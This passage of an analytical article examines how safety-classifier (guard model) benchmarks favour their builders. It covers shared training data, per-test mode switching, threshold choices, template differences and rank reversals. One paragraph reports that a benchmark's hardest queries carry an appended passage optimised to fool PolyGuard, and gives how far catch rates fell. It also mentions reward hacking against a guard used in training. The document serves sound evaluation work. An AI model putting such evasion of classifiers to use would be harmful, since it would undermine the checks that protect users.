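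Two further experiments help explain the home lead. In one, Zhao and colleagues removed the safety rule from BabelGuard's prompt. In the other, they took a checkpoint from before the model had seen a random 10% of the rules and tested it on items for those rules. The combined results are below, again as F1.

| Guard | Plain queries | Rewritten queries | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
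| BabelGuard, rule in training and prompt | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| BabelGuard, rule in training only | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| BabelGuard, rule in prompt only | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| BabelGuard, rule in neither | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| PolyGuard | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

If BabelGuard has trained on examples of a rule, removing that rule from the prompt lowers its average score by only 0.05. Without those examples in training, the average falls by another 0.18. BabelGuard has largely learned the rules from its training data, so the written policy in the prompt explains little of its lead over PolyGuard.

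With the rule in neither place, BabelGuard has no real lead on plain queries, but it still scores twice as high as PolyGuard on rewritten ones. In the rewriting step, a model recast each harmful request as a professional or bureaucratic enquiry, such as a question about an audit. BabelGuard's training data didn't include these rules, but it did include a great many requests rewritten this way, so BabelGuard probably learned to recognise harmful requests written in that style. That skill is of little use unless people really do disguise harmful requests as official enquiries. The comparison is rough because PolyGuard's scores cover all the rules, not just the held-out ones.

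The pipeline also disadvantaged PolyGuard more directly, by building its weaknesses into the test. BabelSafe's hardest queries end with a passage that the team optimised to fool a small version of PolyGuard. The larger PolyGuard catches 21% of unsafe rewritten queries, but only 8% of those with the added passage. NVIDIA's guard, which was not the target, goes from 14% to 17%. The attacks do work on some other models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which falls from 72% to 43%.

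### Do labelling models favour their own students?

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of using one language model both to write a chatbot's training data and to judge its answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had all three large models judge the copies against each other.

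The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same student model. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the average of this result and the equivalent result for Gemini's student.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias score was 23.6% with one small model and 27.9% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the bias is common but not universal. The bias also weakens as the relationship between the models becomes more distant. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are from the same series, did the judging, and to 2.8% with judges from an older series.

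Much of the leakage came from style. After another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier could identify which of the three teachers' students had written an answer 82% of the time.

This part of the finding does not apply to guards, because a guard answers with a verdict of a word or two, which has no style for a judge to reward. A guard can still learn to classify borderline cases the way the model that labelled its training data does.

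In one experiment closer to that situation, the large models acted as labellers, picking the better of two answers the student had produced instead of writing the training answers themselves. Leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, which suggests that a shared labeller matters less than a shared writer. The effect may be larger for guards, though, because Li and colleagues found more leakage on subjective questions than on mathematics, and borderline safety cases are subjective.

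A similar experiment on guards would take few resources. Two models would label the same training and test items, and a team would train one guard on each model's training labels and score both guards against both sets of test labels. Because the texts would be identical, any advantage a guard had on test labels from the same model as its training labels would have to come from the labeller. BabelSafe would be a good candidate, since the same panel of five language models labelled its training and test items.

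### Testing on sources the guard has not seen

Researchers in other fields encountered the problem of shared data sources long before guard models existed. In 2011, the computer-vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained object classifiers on one image collection and found that they usually did worse on others. They also showed that a program could often identify which collection an image came from. In 2019, Michael Wiegand and colleagues found a similar flaw in data on abusive language. In one popular set of tweets, "football" and "commentator" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse because of how its makers had collected the tweets.

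The usual remedy is to hold out whole datasets rather than random items. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. It uses about 105,000 samples from 18 datasets, two of which are similar enough to count as one. Of the resulting 17, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. If a team pooled all the datasets and split the pool at random, a classifier could get most items from those 11 right just by recognising which dataset they came from.

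A held-out dataset usually differs from the training data in its labelling rules as well as its text. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* by relabelling 32,460 items from nine datasets under a single taxonomy to create GuardZoo. Three language models from different companies labelled every item, and the team accepted a label only if all three gave the same verdict and exactly the same harm categories. The other 12,327 items (38%) went to human annotators.

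Mo and colleagues do not report how many of the original labels changed, and the 38% can't stand in for that number because it includes cases where the models agreed that an item was unsafe and differed only on the category. *Protect* (2025), which describes a guard for business use, reports that a teacher model changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by clearing items originally marked as violations. A guard trained on the original labels would have learned those verdicts, and a test with labels from the same source would have counted them as correct.

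Mo and colleagues then trained several guards on seven of the nine sources and kept ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset for testing. Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 91.3% on new items from the seven familiar sources and 36.9% on the two unfamiliar ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's F1 fell from 90.5% to 66.1%.

Part of that fall is due to the mix of items. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that nearly 60% of the familiar test items are unsafe, compared with between 15% and 24% of the unfamiliar ones, and a smaller share of unsafe items lowers F1. But recall, the share of unsafe items a guard catches, does not depend on the mix. The same figures imply that Qwen3Guard's recall was about 96% on familiar sources and at most 35% on unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy on the unfamiliar sources was still 81%, roughly what a guard would get by marking every item safe. Llama Guard 3, trained on the same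 data, had a recall of at least 62% on the unfamiliar sources.

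## How do labelling and scoring choices favour the builder?

After a guard has labelled every item in a test, its own team usually turns the answers into a score and the scores into a ranking. Several defensible choices in these steps can move the team's guard up the table, in addition to the effects that shared rules and shared data have already had on its answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is a useful example because it gives enough detail for a reader to undo the choices made by Alibaba's Qwen team and recalculate the results.

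### Three labels and two modes

Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or, in borderline cases, "controversial". The benchmarks have only the first two labels, so the team converts "controversial" to one of them. Strict mode counts it as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, but the guard's answers are the same in both modes.

The team had few examples of controversial content. To get more, it used its observation that the mix of safe and unsafe training examples changes how tolerant a model becomes. Doubling the share of safe examples, for instance, led a model to pass some borderline items that it had flagged before. The team split its training data into two halves and trained two models on each, one with a mix that made it strict and one with a mix that made it lenient. Each pair then labelled the half it had not trained on, and the team marked items as controversial when the pair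 disagreed. (The text is inconsistent about which mix produced which model, but the method is the same either way.) The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labelling errors.

The controversial label therefore covers items near the line between safe and unsafe, and switching modes changes whether they count as safe or unsafe. On the Arabic part of RTP-LX, a multilingual test of harmful prompts, switching from strict to loose mode lowers the 8B model's F1 from 88.4 to 43.5.

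### Choosing the better mode for each test

Qwen3Guard-8B has a headline average of 90.0 on English prompts, ahead of the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, at 87.0. The Qwen team calculated the 90.0 using the score from whichever mode did better on each of seven tests.

| Test (F1 on prompts) | Strict | Loose | Counted in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
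| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 |

The team published only the last of these averages. The other two are calculated from its scores on each test: 603.6 ÷ 7 = 86.2 for strict mode and 604.1 ÷ 7 = 86.3 for loose mode. Qwen3Guard-8B falls behind PolyGuard when either mode is used throughout, so its first place depends on the rule. The whole gain over strict mode comes from ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset, where switching to loose mode adds 13.9 and 12.5 points. The smaller versions also lose their leads over PolyGuard. In its better fixed mode, the 4B model drops from 89.3 to 86.2 and the 0.6B model from 88.1 to 84.7.

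Picking the better mode for each test never gives a lower average than using one mode throughout. It would raise the expected average even if the two modes were equally good and their scores differed only by chance. Every rival had just one attempt at each test.

An experiment in the same report helps separate the value of the third label from that of the rule. The team trained a 4B version without the controversial label, and it averages 85.8 on the seven tests. At the same stage of training, the version with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 when the better mode is used for each test. On English prompts, the label adds nothing to the average when the guard stays in one mode, so the 3.6-point gain comes entirely from switching modes between tests.

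The rule matters much less on English responses. The published average is 83.9, and fixing the mode gives 83.6 (strict) or 82.4 (loose). WildGuard, the next best guard, scores 79.9.

The Qwen team has a serious argument for its rule, because benchmarks follow conflicting policies and no single boundary suits them all. WildGuard, for example, fits Aegis well but flags too much on OpenAI's dataset. The team suggests that some benchmark makers let borderline prompts through on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others want them blocked. An operator who knows which approach a product needs can choose the matching mode. The team also discloses its method in its tables, which show both modes, underline the scores it used and explain the rule in a note, although the caption of the opening chart omits the rule.

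This defence supports the 90.0 as an estimate of what Qwen3Guard can do once someone has chosen the right mode. An operator could probably find that mode with a few hundred labelled examples from a product's own traffic. But it does not support the 3-point lead over PolyGuard, because nobody adjusted PolyGuard to suit each test. Many guards output a probability, so an operator could make them stricter or more lenient too.

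A fairer table would list the two modes as separate competitors. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents another Alibaba team's guard, does this. Across its ten prompt tests, Qwen3Guard-8B averages 78.1 in loose mode and 77.7 in strict mode, both below PolyGuard's 79.4. The Qwen team's rule would have given Qwen3Guard-8B 81.9 and put it ahead again. It would also be fair to choose the mode on a separate validation sample and publish the choice before running the test.

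### Which tests count towards the average

A team also decides which tests to average, and one unusual test can dominate the average. For Chinese prompts, the Qwen team averaged Chinese translations of ToxicChat and WildGuardTest with PolST, an in-house test of politically sensitive topics. PolST has 1,412 prompts, 862 of them harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B scores 88.6 on it in strict mode, and no rival scores above 48.3.

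Those rival scores are low. Because 61% of the prompts are harmful, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 76. The rivals must be missing a large share of the harmful prompts, as one would expect if their policies have no matching rule. Qwen3Guard's policy does have one, which covers demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or cause social harm. Even Qwen3Guard scores only 72.3 in loose mode, below 76, so much of what PolST counts as harmful falls in the controversial band.

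The next table shows how the choices of tests and mode together affect Qwen3Guard-8B's lead over PolyGuard on Chinese prompts. The leads are calculated from the published scores.

| Qwen3Guard-8B's setting | With PolST | Without PolST |
|---|---|---|
| Better mode on each test | 16.7 points ahead | 4.9 points ahead |
| Loose throughout | 10.2 points ahead | 3.3 points ahead |
| Strict throughout | 13.1 points ahead | 0.5 points behind |

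On Chinese responses, leaving out PolST cuts Qwen3Guard's lead over the next best guard from 24.1 points to 9.9, and the runner-up changes from NVIDIA's guard to WildGuard. Qwen3Guard is still clearly the best guard on the remaining tests, but they are not fully independent of it because the Qwen team translated them with the same in-house translation system it had used to make part of the guard's training data.

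PolST, like Roblox's test, is useful to an operator who has to enforce the rules behind it. But averaging its scores with the others is misleading, because a reader will take a lead of 16.7 points as a sign of much better detection of harm in Chinese, when most of that lead comes from one category. PolST is also an in-house dataset, so the makers of the rival guards can't check its labels.

The English average for responses also includes "Think", a test that the Qwen team made. It consists of reasoning traces and responses that reasoning models produced for prompts from BeaverTails, an older public dataset. This test is public and affects the average less. Leaving it out reduces Qwen3Guard-8B's lead over WildGuard from 4.0 points to 2.5. Qwen's guard also doesn't always score highest on it. When the YuFeng-XGuard team ran several guards on the test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 86.1,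 compared with 84.2 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode.

The YuFeng-XGuard team made a similar choice with S-Eval. It adopted the benchmark's taxonomy as its own policy and calls the benchmark's data "a key foundation" of its training set. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scores 91.1 on S-Eval's responses, compared with 78.5 for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode and 62.9 in loose mode. *YuFeng-XGuard* averages S-Eval with six other tests of responses, and the team's guard ranks first with 85.7. Without S-Eval, its average falls to 84.9 and it loses first place to Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode, which averages 85.9.

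The simple remedy is for a team to print the scores on its own benchmark in separate columns and leave them out of every average. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SafeAtlas-VL*, which presents both a benchmark and a guard for images and text. Their 8B guard has an F1 of 95.4 on that benchmark's user requests, more than 9 points above the best rival, so including that score would have widened their lead.

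The Qwen team was more cautious about home tests in another experiment. It used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as part of the reward for training a small chat model to be safer, but graded the result with WildGuard and a large Qwen model instead, because a model can learn to get high scores from the guard used in training without becoming safer. With written reasoning turned off, WildGuard rated 98.1% of the trained model's responses safe, and the large Qwen model rated 86.5% safe. The large Qwen model was the stricter judge, although it was not fully independent, because a version of it had helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data.

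### Thresholds

Strict and loose modes work much like two thresholds. Papers commonly count an item as unsafe when a guard gives it at least a 0.5 probability of being unsafe. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested this convention in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages. For Llama Guard 3 8B and Google's ShieldGemma 9B, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. The threshold made almost no difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model in the same test. Leaving every guard at 0.5 therefore understates the performance of some, and a team that tunes the threshold for its own guard while leaving rivals at their defaults gives itself an advantage.

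Wang and colleagues' guard gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, and they set a different threshold for each benchmark, from 20 for HarmBench's prompts to 65 for OpenAI's moderation dataset. The rival guards kept their built-in rules. Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds on a benchmark's official validation set where one existed and on their own validation set otherwise, not on the test items. Even so, only their guard could adapt to each benchmark's policy.

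In that comparison, Qwen3Guard lacked the flexibility. On four text-only tests, Wang and colleagues' guard averages 83.7, while Qwen3Guard-8B averages 82.5 in loose mode and 81.1 in strict mode. If Qwen3Guard could use its better mode on each test, it would average 84.2 and rank first.

One remedy is to report AUPRC, which covers all thresholds. Tasawong and colleagues use it as their main measure and put F1 in an appendix. AUPRC does not show how a guard will perform at the one threshold a product uses, so *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on a guard called LLaDA-Guard, also reports F1 at a threshold of 0.5 for every model and dataset. Applying the same threshold to every guard is still not neutral, because 0.5 can be near the best setting for one guard and far from it for another, as the results for Llama Guard 3 suggest.

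Setting thresholds by their consequences would be fairer. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, chooses the threshold with the highest F1 among those that keep the false positive rate at or below 1%. It sets this limit because users start ignoring or bypassing a detector that raises more false alarms. It publishes the threshold and applies it to every dataset. It also reports how far the threshold would have to move on each dataset to keep the same false positive rate, which shows whether one setting suits them all. A comparison of guards could apply this procedure to every competitor, using the same validation data.

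### Prompt templates and unreadable answers

Most current guards are language models, so they need a prompt that tells them what to do. A team knows the right prompt for its own guard but has to adapt rival guards to the test. The YuFeng-XGuard team gave gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy consisting of the standards it had used to label its own training data. This probably helped gpt-oss-safeguard on S-Eval, but it was the wrong policy for benchmarks that other teams had labelled.

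Some guards cannot use the information in the prompt at all. In the *AdaGuard* comparison, Qwen3Guard received the custom policy as background text but kept its fixed list of harms, and it caught about 2% of the violations in DynaBench. Another guard, Laya, had a built-in limit of 512 tokens, which cut off part of the input in every example of the AdaptiveSafety test. AdaGuard's limit was 16,000 tokens. AdaGuard's makers include Laya's scores in the table but say that they do not show what Laya could do with the full text.

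Differences in set-up can be hard to spot from the scores alone. The two Alibaba teams both ran PolyGuard on the responses in XSTest, a test of exaggerated safety. The Qwen team reports an F1 of 63.4 and the YuFeng-XGuard team 35.2. The scores for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each differ by only about 3 points between the two papers, so a different version of the test is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. The main reason could be how each team prompted PolyGuard or read its answers.

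The best protection is to use the template that the rival guard's makers published, print it in full, and reproduce one of their published scores before reporting new ones. Scores copied from other papers need similar care. Wang and colleagues mark them, leave a table cell blank when the task or data split does not match, and give a guard an average only if it has a score for every test.

Even a good prompt sometimes produces an answer that the scoring program can't read. AdaGuard's makers count these answers as errors and report how many each model produced. On the 1,000 AdaptiveSafety examples, YuFeng-XGuard produced 139, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced 103 and AdaGuard-8B produced 8. Gemini's accuracy is 72.1% and GPT-5.2's is 76.1% when all 1,000 examples count. If only the readable answers count, Gemini rises to 80.4% and overtakes GPT-5.2, which had just two unreadable answers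 and rises to 76.3%.

AdaGuard was also trained on the required format. A model must list the violated rules in the order they appear in the policy, and the scoring program rejects a correct list in the wrong order. During training, AdaGuard received a higher reward for getting the order right. Some of Gemini's 103 failures may therefore be correct verdicts that a more lenient program would have accepted.

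Dropping unreadable answers can also bias the score, because a model may fail most often on the hardest items. Dropping them hides failures that matter to an operator, who needs a guard that gives usable answers. A good report would give the number of unreadable answers and the score with and without them. AdaGuard's table of failures makes this possible. When the score depends only on whether an item is safe, the scoring program should accept any clear verdict, whatever its format.

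### Turning several labels into two

The benchmark may have a middle label too. Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 2,000 user requests, 400 at each of five risk levels. To calculate F1, they count the middle level, "boundary uncertain", as unsafe. In the data they used to define the levels, 55.8% of requests and 48.5% of responses at this level were unsafe, so they could easily have counted it as safe instead.

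That decision determines the correct answer for a fifth of the test. If the middle level counts as unsafe, 60% of requests are unsafe, compared with 40% if it counts as safe. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.75 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. Counting the middle level as unsafe therefore favours strict guards over lenient ones, and counting it as safe does the reverse. A builder knows how strict its own guard is, so it can tell which choice would help it.

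Tasawong and colleagues faced the same decision with their "sensitive" label, which covers cases such as criticism of Thailand's royal family, where their annotators disagreed. They count sensitive prompts as safe because the chatbot can still answer them carefully, and sensitive responses as harmful because they may still contain risky material. These reasons are based on how a guard is used and do not depend on which guard benefits. They also report results without the sensitive items, so readers can check how much the choice matters. They consider those results less useful because ambiguous cases are the main difficulty in judging cultural safety.

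## Do guard models change rank when the benchmark changes?

A guard model can score higher on its maker's benchmark without moving up the rankings. Rank reversals, where two guards change order because the benchmark or scoring rule has changed, matter more to someone choosing a guard. The English prompt results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* are useful for finding reversals because they cover seven guards that Alibaba's Qwen team did not build and had no obvious reason to favour. The table gives these guards' F1 scores and leaves out Qwen3Guard, whose average depends on switching modes between tests.

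| Guard | OpenAI's dataset | ToxicChat | Aegis | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.5 | 53.8 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 73.5 | 51.3 | 67.8 | 70.6 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 73.0 |
| WildGuard | 72.1 | 70.8 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 88.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 82.1 | 69.4 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 54.2 |
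| ShieldGemma-27B | 80.5 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 71.6 | 84.4 | 57.3 | 54.3 |
| NemoGuard | 81.0 | 75.6 | 81.4 | 86.8 | 98.5 | 75.2 | 81.6 |
| PolyGuard | 74.1 | 71.5 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 88.1 |

Five of the seven guards come first on at least one benchmark. Google's ShieldGemma-9B is first on OpenAI's moderation dataset and last on WildGuardTest, while WildGuard is first on WildGuardTest and last on OpenAI's dataset. NemoGuard, which NVIDIA trained on Aegis 2.0, is first on Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat. PolyGuard has the highest average.

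Only WildGuard and NemoGuard have a home benchmark in the table. Each finishes first on it, but they lead PolyGuard by only 0.8 and 0.5 points respectively. When Hoover and colleagues ran NemoGuard three times on Aegis 2.0 with different random seeds, its F1 had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a half-point lead could easily disappear in another run. Variation of that size is far too small to explain the reversal between WildGuard and ShieldGemma-9B, where WildGuard trails by 10 points on OpenAI's dataset and leads by nearly 35 on WildGuardTest.

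### How far do the benchmarks agree?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of guards and d is the difference between a guard's two ranks. For OpenAI's dataset and WildGuardTest, the squared differences add up to 92, so the correlation is 1 − 552 ÷ 336, or −0.64.

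The next table gives this and other correlations, all calculated from the scores above.

| Pair of benchmarks | All seven guards | Without the two ShieldGemma models |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis and Aegis 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Aegis and WildGuardTest | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| HarmBench and WildGuardTest | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset | 0.36 | 0.50 |
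| ToxicChat and WildGuardTest | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's dataset and WildGuardTest | −0.64 | −0.30 |

When all seven guards are included, their rankings are most similar on the two Aegis sets, both from NVIDIA. A guard that does well on WildGuardTest tends to do badly on OpenAI's dataset, but much of that pattern comes from the two ShieldGemma models, which are closely related and have similar scores, so they are not really separate evidence.

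Correlations across so few guards are also unreliable. With seven guards, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on safety benchmarks for AI agents. Across seven models, two of its measures had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When seven of the 18 were repeatedly drawn at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

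Still, the seven guards' rankings agree across the seven benchmarks more than they would by chance. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, is 0.40. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports a W of only 0.10 for twelve language models on four agent benchmarks, which is no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of them and the safest on a third. Those four benchmarks cover different kinds of behaviour, such as carrying out harmful tasks and obeying instructions planted by an attacker, so their rankings are less likely to agree than those from benchmarks that all test whether a guard can spot a harmful prompt.

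### Estimating home advantage from the table

With several rivals and several away benchmarks, home advantage is the guard's lead over the average rival on its home benchmark minus its average lead on the away benchmarks. The table shows each step for WildGuard and NemoGuard. The first Aegis set is also NVIDIA's, so it does not count as an away benchmark for NemoGuard.

| Benchmark | WildGuard's lead over the average rival | NemoGuard's lead over the average rival |
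|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 17.6 (home) | 9.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3 | 10.5 (home) |
| Aegis | 14.4 | left out |
| ToxicChat | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| OpenAI's dataset | −6.4 | 4.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| HarmBench | 17.6 | −10.1 |
| Average away lead | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Home advantage | about 11 | about 7 |

*YuFeng-XGuard*, from another Alibaba team, reports scores for most of the same guards on ten prompt benchmarks, and these give similar estimates of home advantage. WildGuard's is about 10 points and NemoGuard's about 7 when each is compared with the other, both Llama Guards, ShieldGemma-9B, PolyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The guards and benchmarks largely overlap with those in the first set of results, so this mainly shows that the estimate holds under a second team's set-up. The ranking on the home benchmarks differs from the first set. PolyGuard beats WildGuard by 0.2 points on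 WildGuardTest and NemoGuard by 0.3 on Aegis 2.0, so a guard can have a sizeable home advantage and still not rank first on its own team's benchmark.

For responses, WildGuard's home advantage is about −0.5 points in the Qwen team's scores, and it ranks only third on WildGuardTest. NemoGuard's home advantage is again about 7 points. Rao and colleagues' own results also showed an advantage for WildGuard on prompts and none on responses.

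### What changes the estimate?

The estimated home advantage depends heavily on which rivals are included. WildGuard's is about 22 points over each ShieldGemma model, 7 over each Llama Guard, 5 over NemoGuard and 2 over PolyGuard, so the average of 11 describes none of these comparisons well. Removing the two ShieldGemma models, which are weak rivals, lowers WildGuard's estimate to about 5.5 and raises NemoGuard's to about 9, reversing their order.

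The choice of away benchmarks also affects the measured home advantage, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely they spread the scores. The gap between the best and worst guard is 10 points on OpenAI's dataset and 42 on HarmBench, so HarmBench has far more influence on an average of leads. NemoGuard does badly on HarmBench, and leaving that benchmark out cuts NemoGuard's home advantage from about 7 to 3.4 and raises WildGuard's from 11 to about 13.

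SimpleSafetyTests is easy enough that five of the seven guards score at least 98, which means even a much better guard could lead four of its rivals by only a point or two. Its lead will look larger on its own team's benchmark if that benchmark is harder, even if the team gained nothing from writing it. Comparing ranks avoids the unequal scales, but it treats a gap of 0.1 points like one of 20. WildGuard's average rank is 3.4 on other teams' benchmarks and NemoGuard's is 3.0, so each gains about two places on its own team's benchmark.

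Shared training data probably lowers WildGuard's estimate. WildGuard's training set includes part of the first Aegis dataset, and without that dataset the estimate is 12.6. PolyGuard's training set includes translations of WildGuard's data, so WildGuardTest resembles PolyGuard's training data as well. Without PolyGuard in the comparison, WildGuard's estimate is 12.8.

Teams now commonly train their guards on data released by a benchmark's builders. LLaDA-Guard, the guard in *Safety Reconstructed*, was trained entirely on WildGuard's training set and Aegis 2.0. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same two sources for a guard of the same name, which has an F1 of 87.5 on WildGuardTest prompts, against 88.5 for WildGuard in the same comparison. Training on this data can shrink the home team's lead without making the benchmark any fairer to guards trained without it.

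A more serious problem is that the same calculation produces large "advantages" for guards that have no home benchmark in the table. The advantage is 17.6 points for ShieldGemma-9B on OpenAI's dataset, 20.7 for ShieldGemma-27B on ToxicChat, and 22.1 for Llama Guard 4 on HarmBench. Neither Google nor Meta made any of these benchmarks. In all, six pairings of a guard with someone else's benchmark show a larger advantage than the 11 points WildGuard has on its own WildGuardTest. WildGuard also has almost exactly the same advantage, 11.0 points, on HarmBench.

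An estimate of 11 points is therefore weak evidence that WildGuard benefits because its makers also wrote the test. Any guard happens to suit some benchmarks better than others, and the formula cannot separate that from an advantage due to the shared maker. Experiments that change the training data are better evidence. For example, Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard without its synthetic jailbreaks.

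### Reversals due to strictness

WildGuard seems to come last on OpenAI's dataset mostly because its default threshold is too strict for that dataset and flags too many harmless prompts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, NemoGuard has a higher F1 than WildGuard on this dataset (77.5 to 72.6), but both have an AUPRC of 85.2. AUPRC does not depend on a threshold, so WildGuard is about as good as NemoGuard at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

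WildGuard is also strict on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. It lets 77% of them through, compared with 90% for ShieldGemma-9B and 95% for Llama Guard 3.

ShieldGemma-9B's first place on OpenAI's dataset has a different explanation, because it also has the highest AUPRC there, 88.7. Its lead may be partly because OpenAI's dataset covers traditional moderation topics such as hate, harassment and sexual content, and Google built ShieldGemma around a similar list.

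ShieldGemma-9B's last place on WildGuardTest fits its results on HarmBench, which the WildGuard team did not make. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a guard cannot raise a false alarm and its F1 depends only on recall. ShieldGemma-9B's F1 of 60.6 means that it caught about 43% of the prompts. A guard that misses more than half of HarmBench's prompts will probably do badly on WildGuardTest too, regardless of who built that benchmark.

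Anyone using ShieldGemma's scores should be careful, though. The 27B model has an F1 of 72.9 on ToxicChat in the Qwen team's table but 30.2 in *Safety Reconstructed*. ShieldGemma needs a written policy in its prompt, so the two teams may have set it up differently. Hoover and colleagues also found that its F1 varied between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 11 points on the public benchmarks.

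FlexBench isolates the effect of strictness by keeping the prompts the same and moving the line between safe and unsafe. Ding and colleagues took prompts from five public datasets and had annotators rate each one on a five-level severity scale, from benign to extreme. Under the strict rule, everything above benign is unsafe. The moderate rule also allows low-severity prompts, and the loose rule allows everything below high severity. For each rule, the researchers used separate validation data to choose a new threshold for each guard, and gave GPT-5 written instructions that matched the rule.

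Half of the 2,000 test prompts are benign and the rest are split evenly between the other four levels. The last row of the table, calculated from that mix, shows the F1 of a guard that flags everything.

| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
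| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

WildGuard leads GPT-5 by about 8 points under the strict rule and trails it by about 12 under the loose one. The prompts and the team that built the test are the same in both cases, so home advantage cannot explain the reversal. Part of each guard's drop in score comes from fewer prompts counting as unsafe under the looser rules, but that affects every model and would not by itself put GPT-5 ahead.

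Changing the threshold does not fix the problem either, since each guard in this table already had a separate threshold for each rule. Their makers mostly trained them to separate safe from unsafe content, and such training can leave a guard good at spotting any sign of harm but poor at telling mild harm from severe harm. Llama Guard 3's results under the first two rules are close to those of a guard that flags everything, so the threshold search may have picked a threshold that flags nearly everything.

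Ding and colleagues also built both a guard model, FlexGuard, and a benchmark, FlexBench. Averaged over the three rules, FlexGuard leads BingoGuard by 7.6 points on FlexBench prompts. It trails BingoGuard by 0.3 points on five public prompt benchmarks, so its home advantage is about 8 points.

Work on chat models also suggests that the scoring method can matter more than the choice of prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks that measure how often a chat model gives unsafe answers and tested 13 models on every combination of prompt set and scoring method. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scoring method changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. They call the difference suggestive because the sample is small.

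In their results, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, and the models in the middle moved most. One model adapted for finance moved across nine rank positions. In the Qwen team's table, however, ShieldGemma-9B and WildGuard each rank first on one benchmark and last on another. Buyers of guard models therefore can't count on the top and bottom ranks staying the same.

### Reversals due to subject matter

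Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found that the benchmarks ranked chat models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

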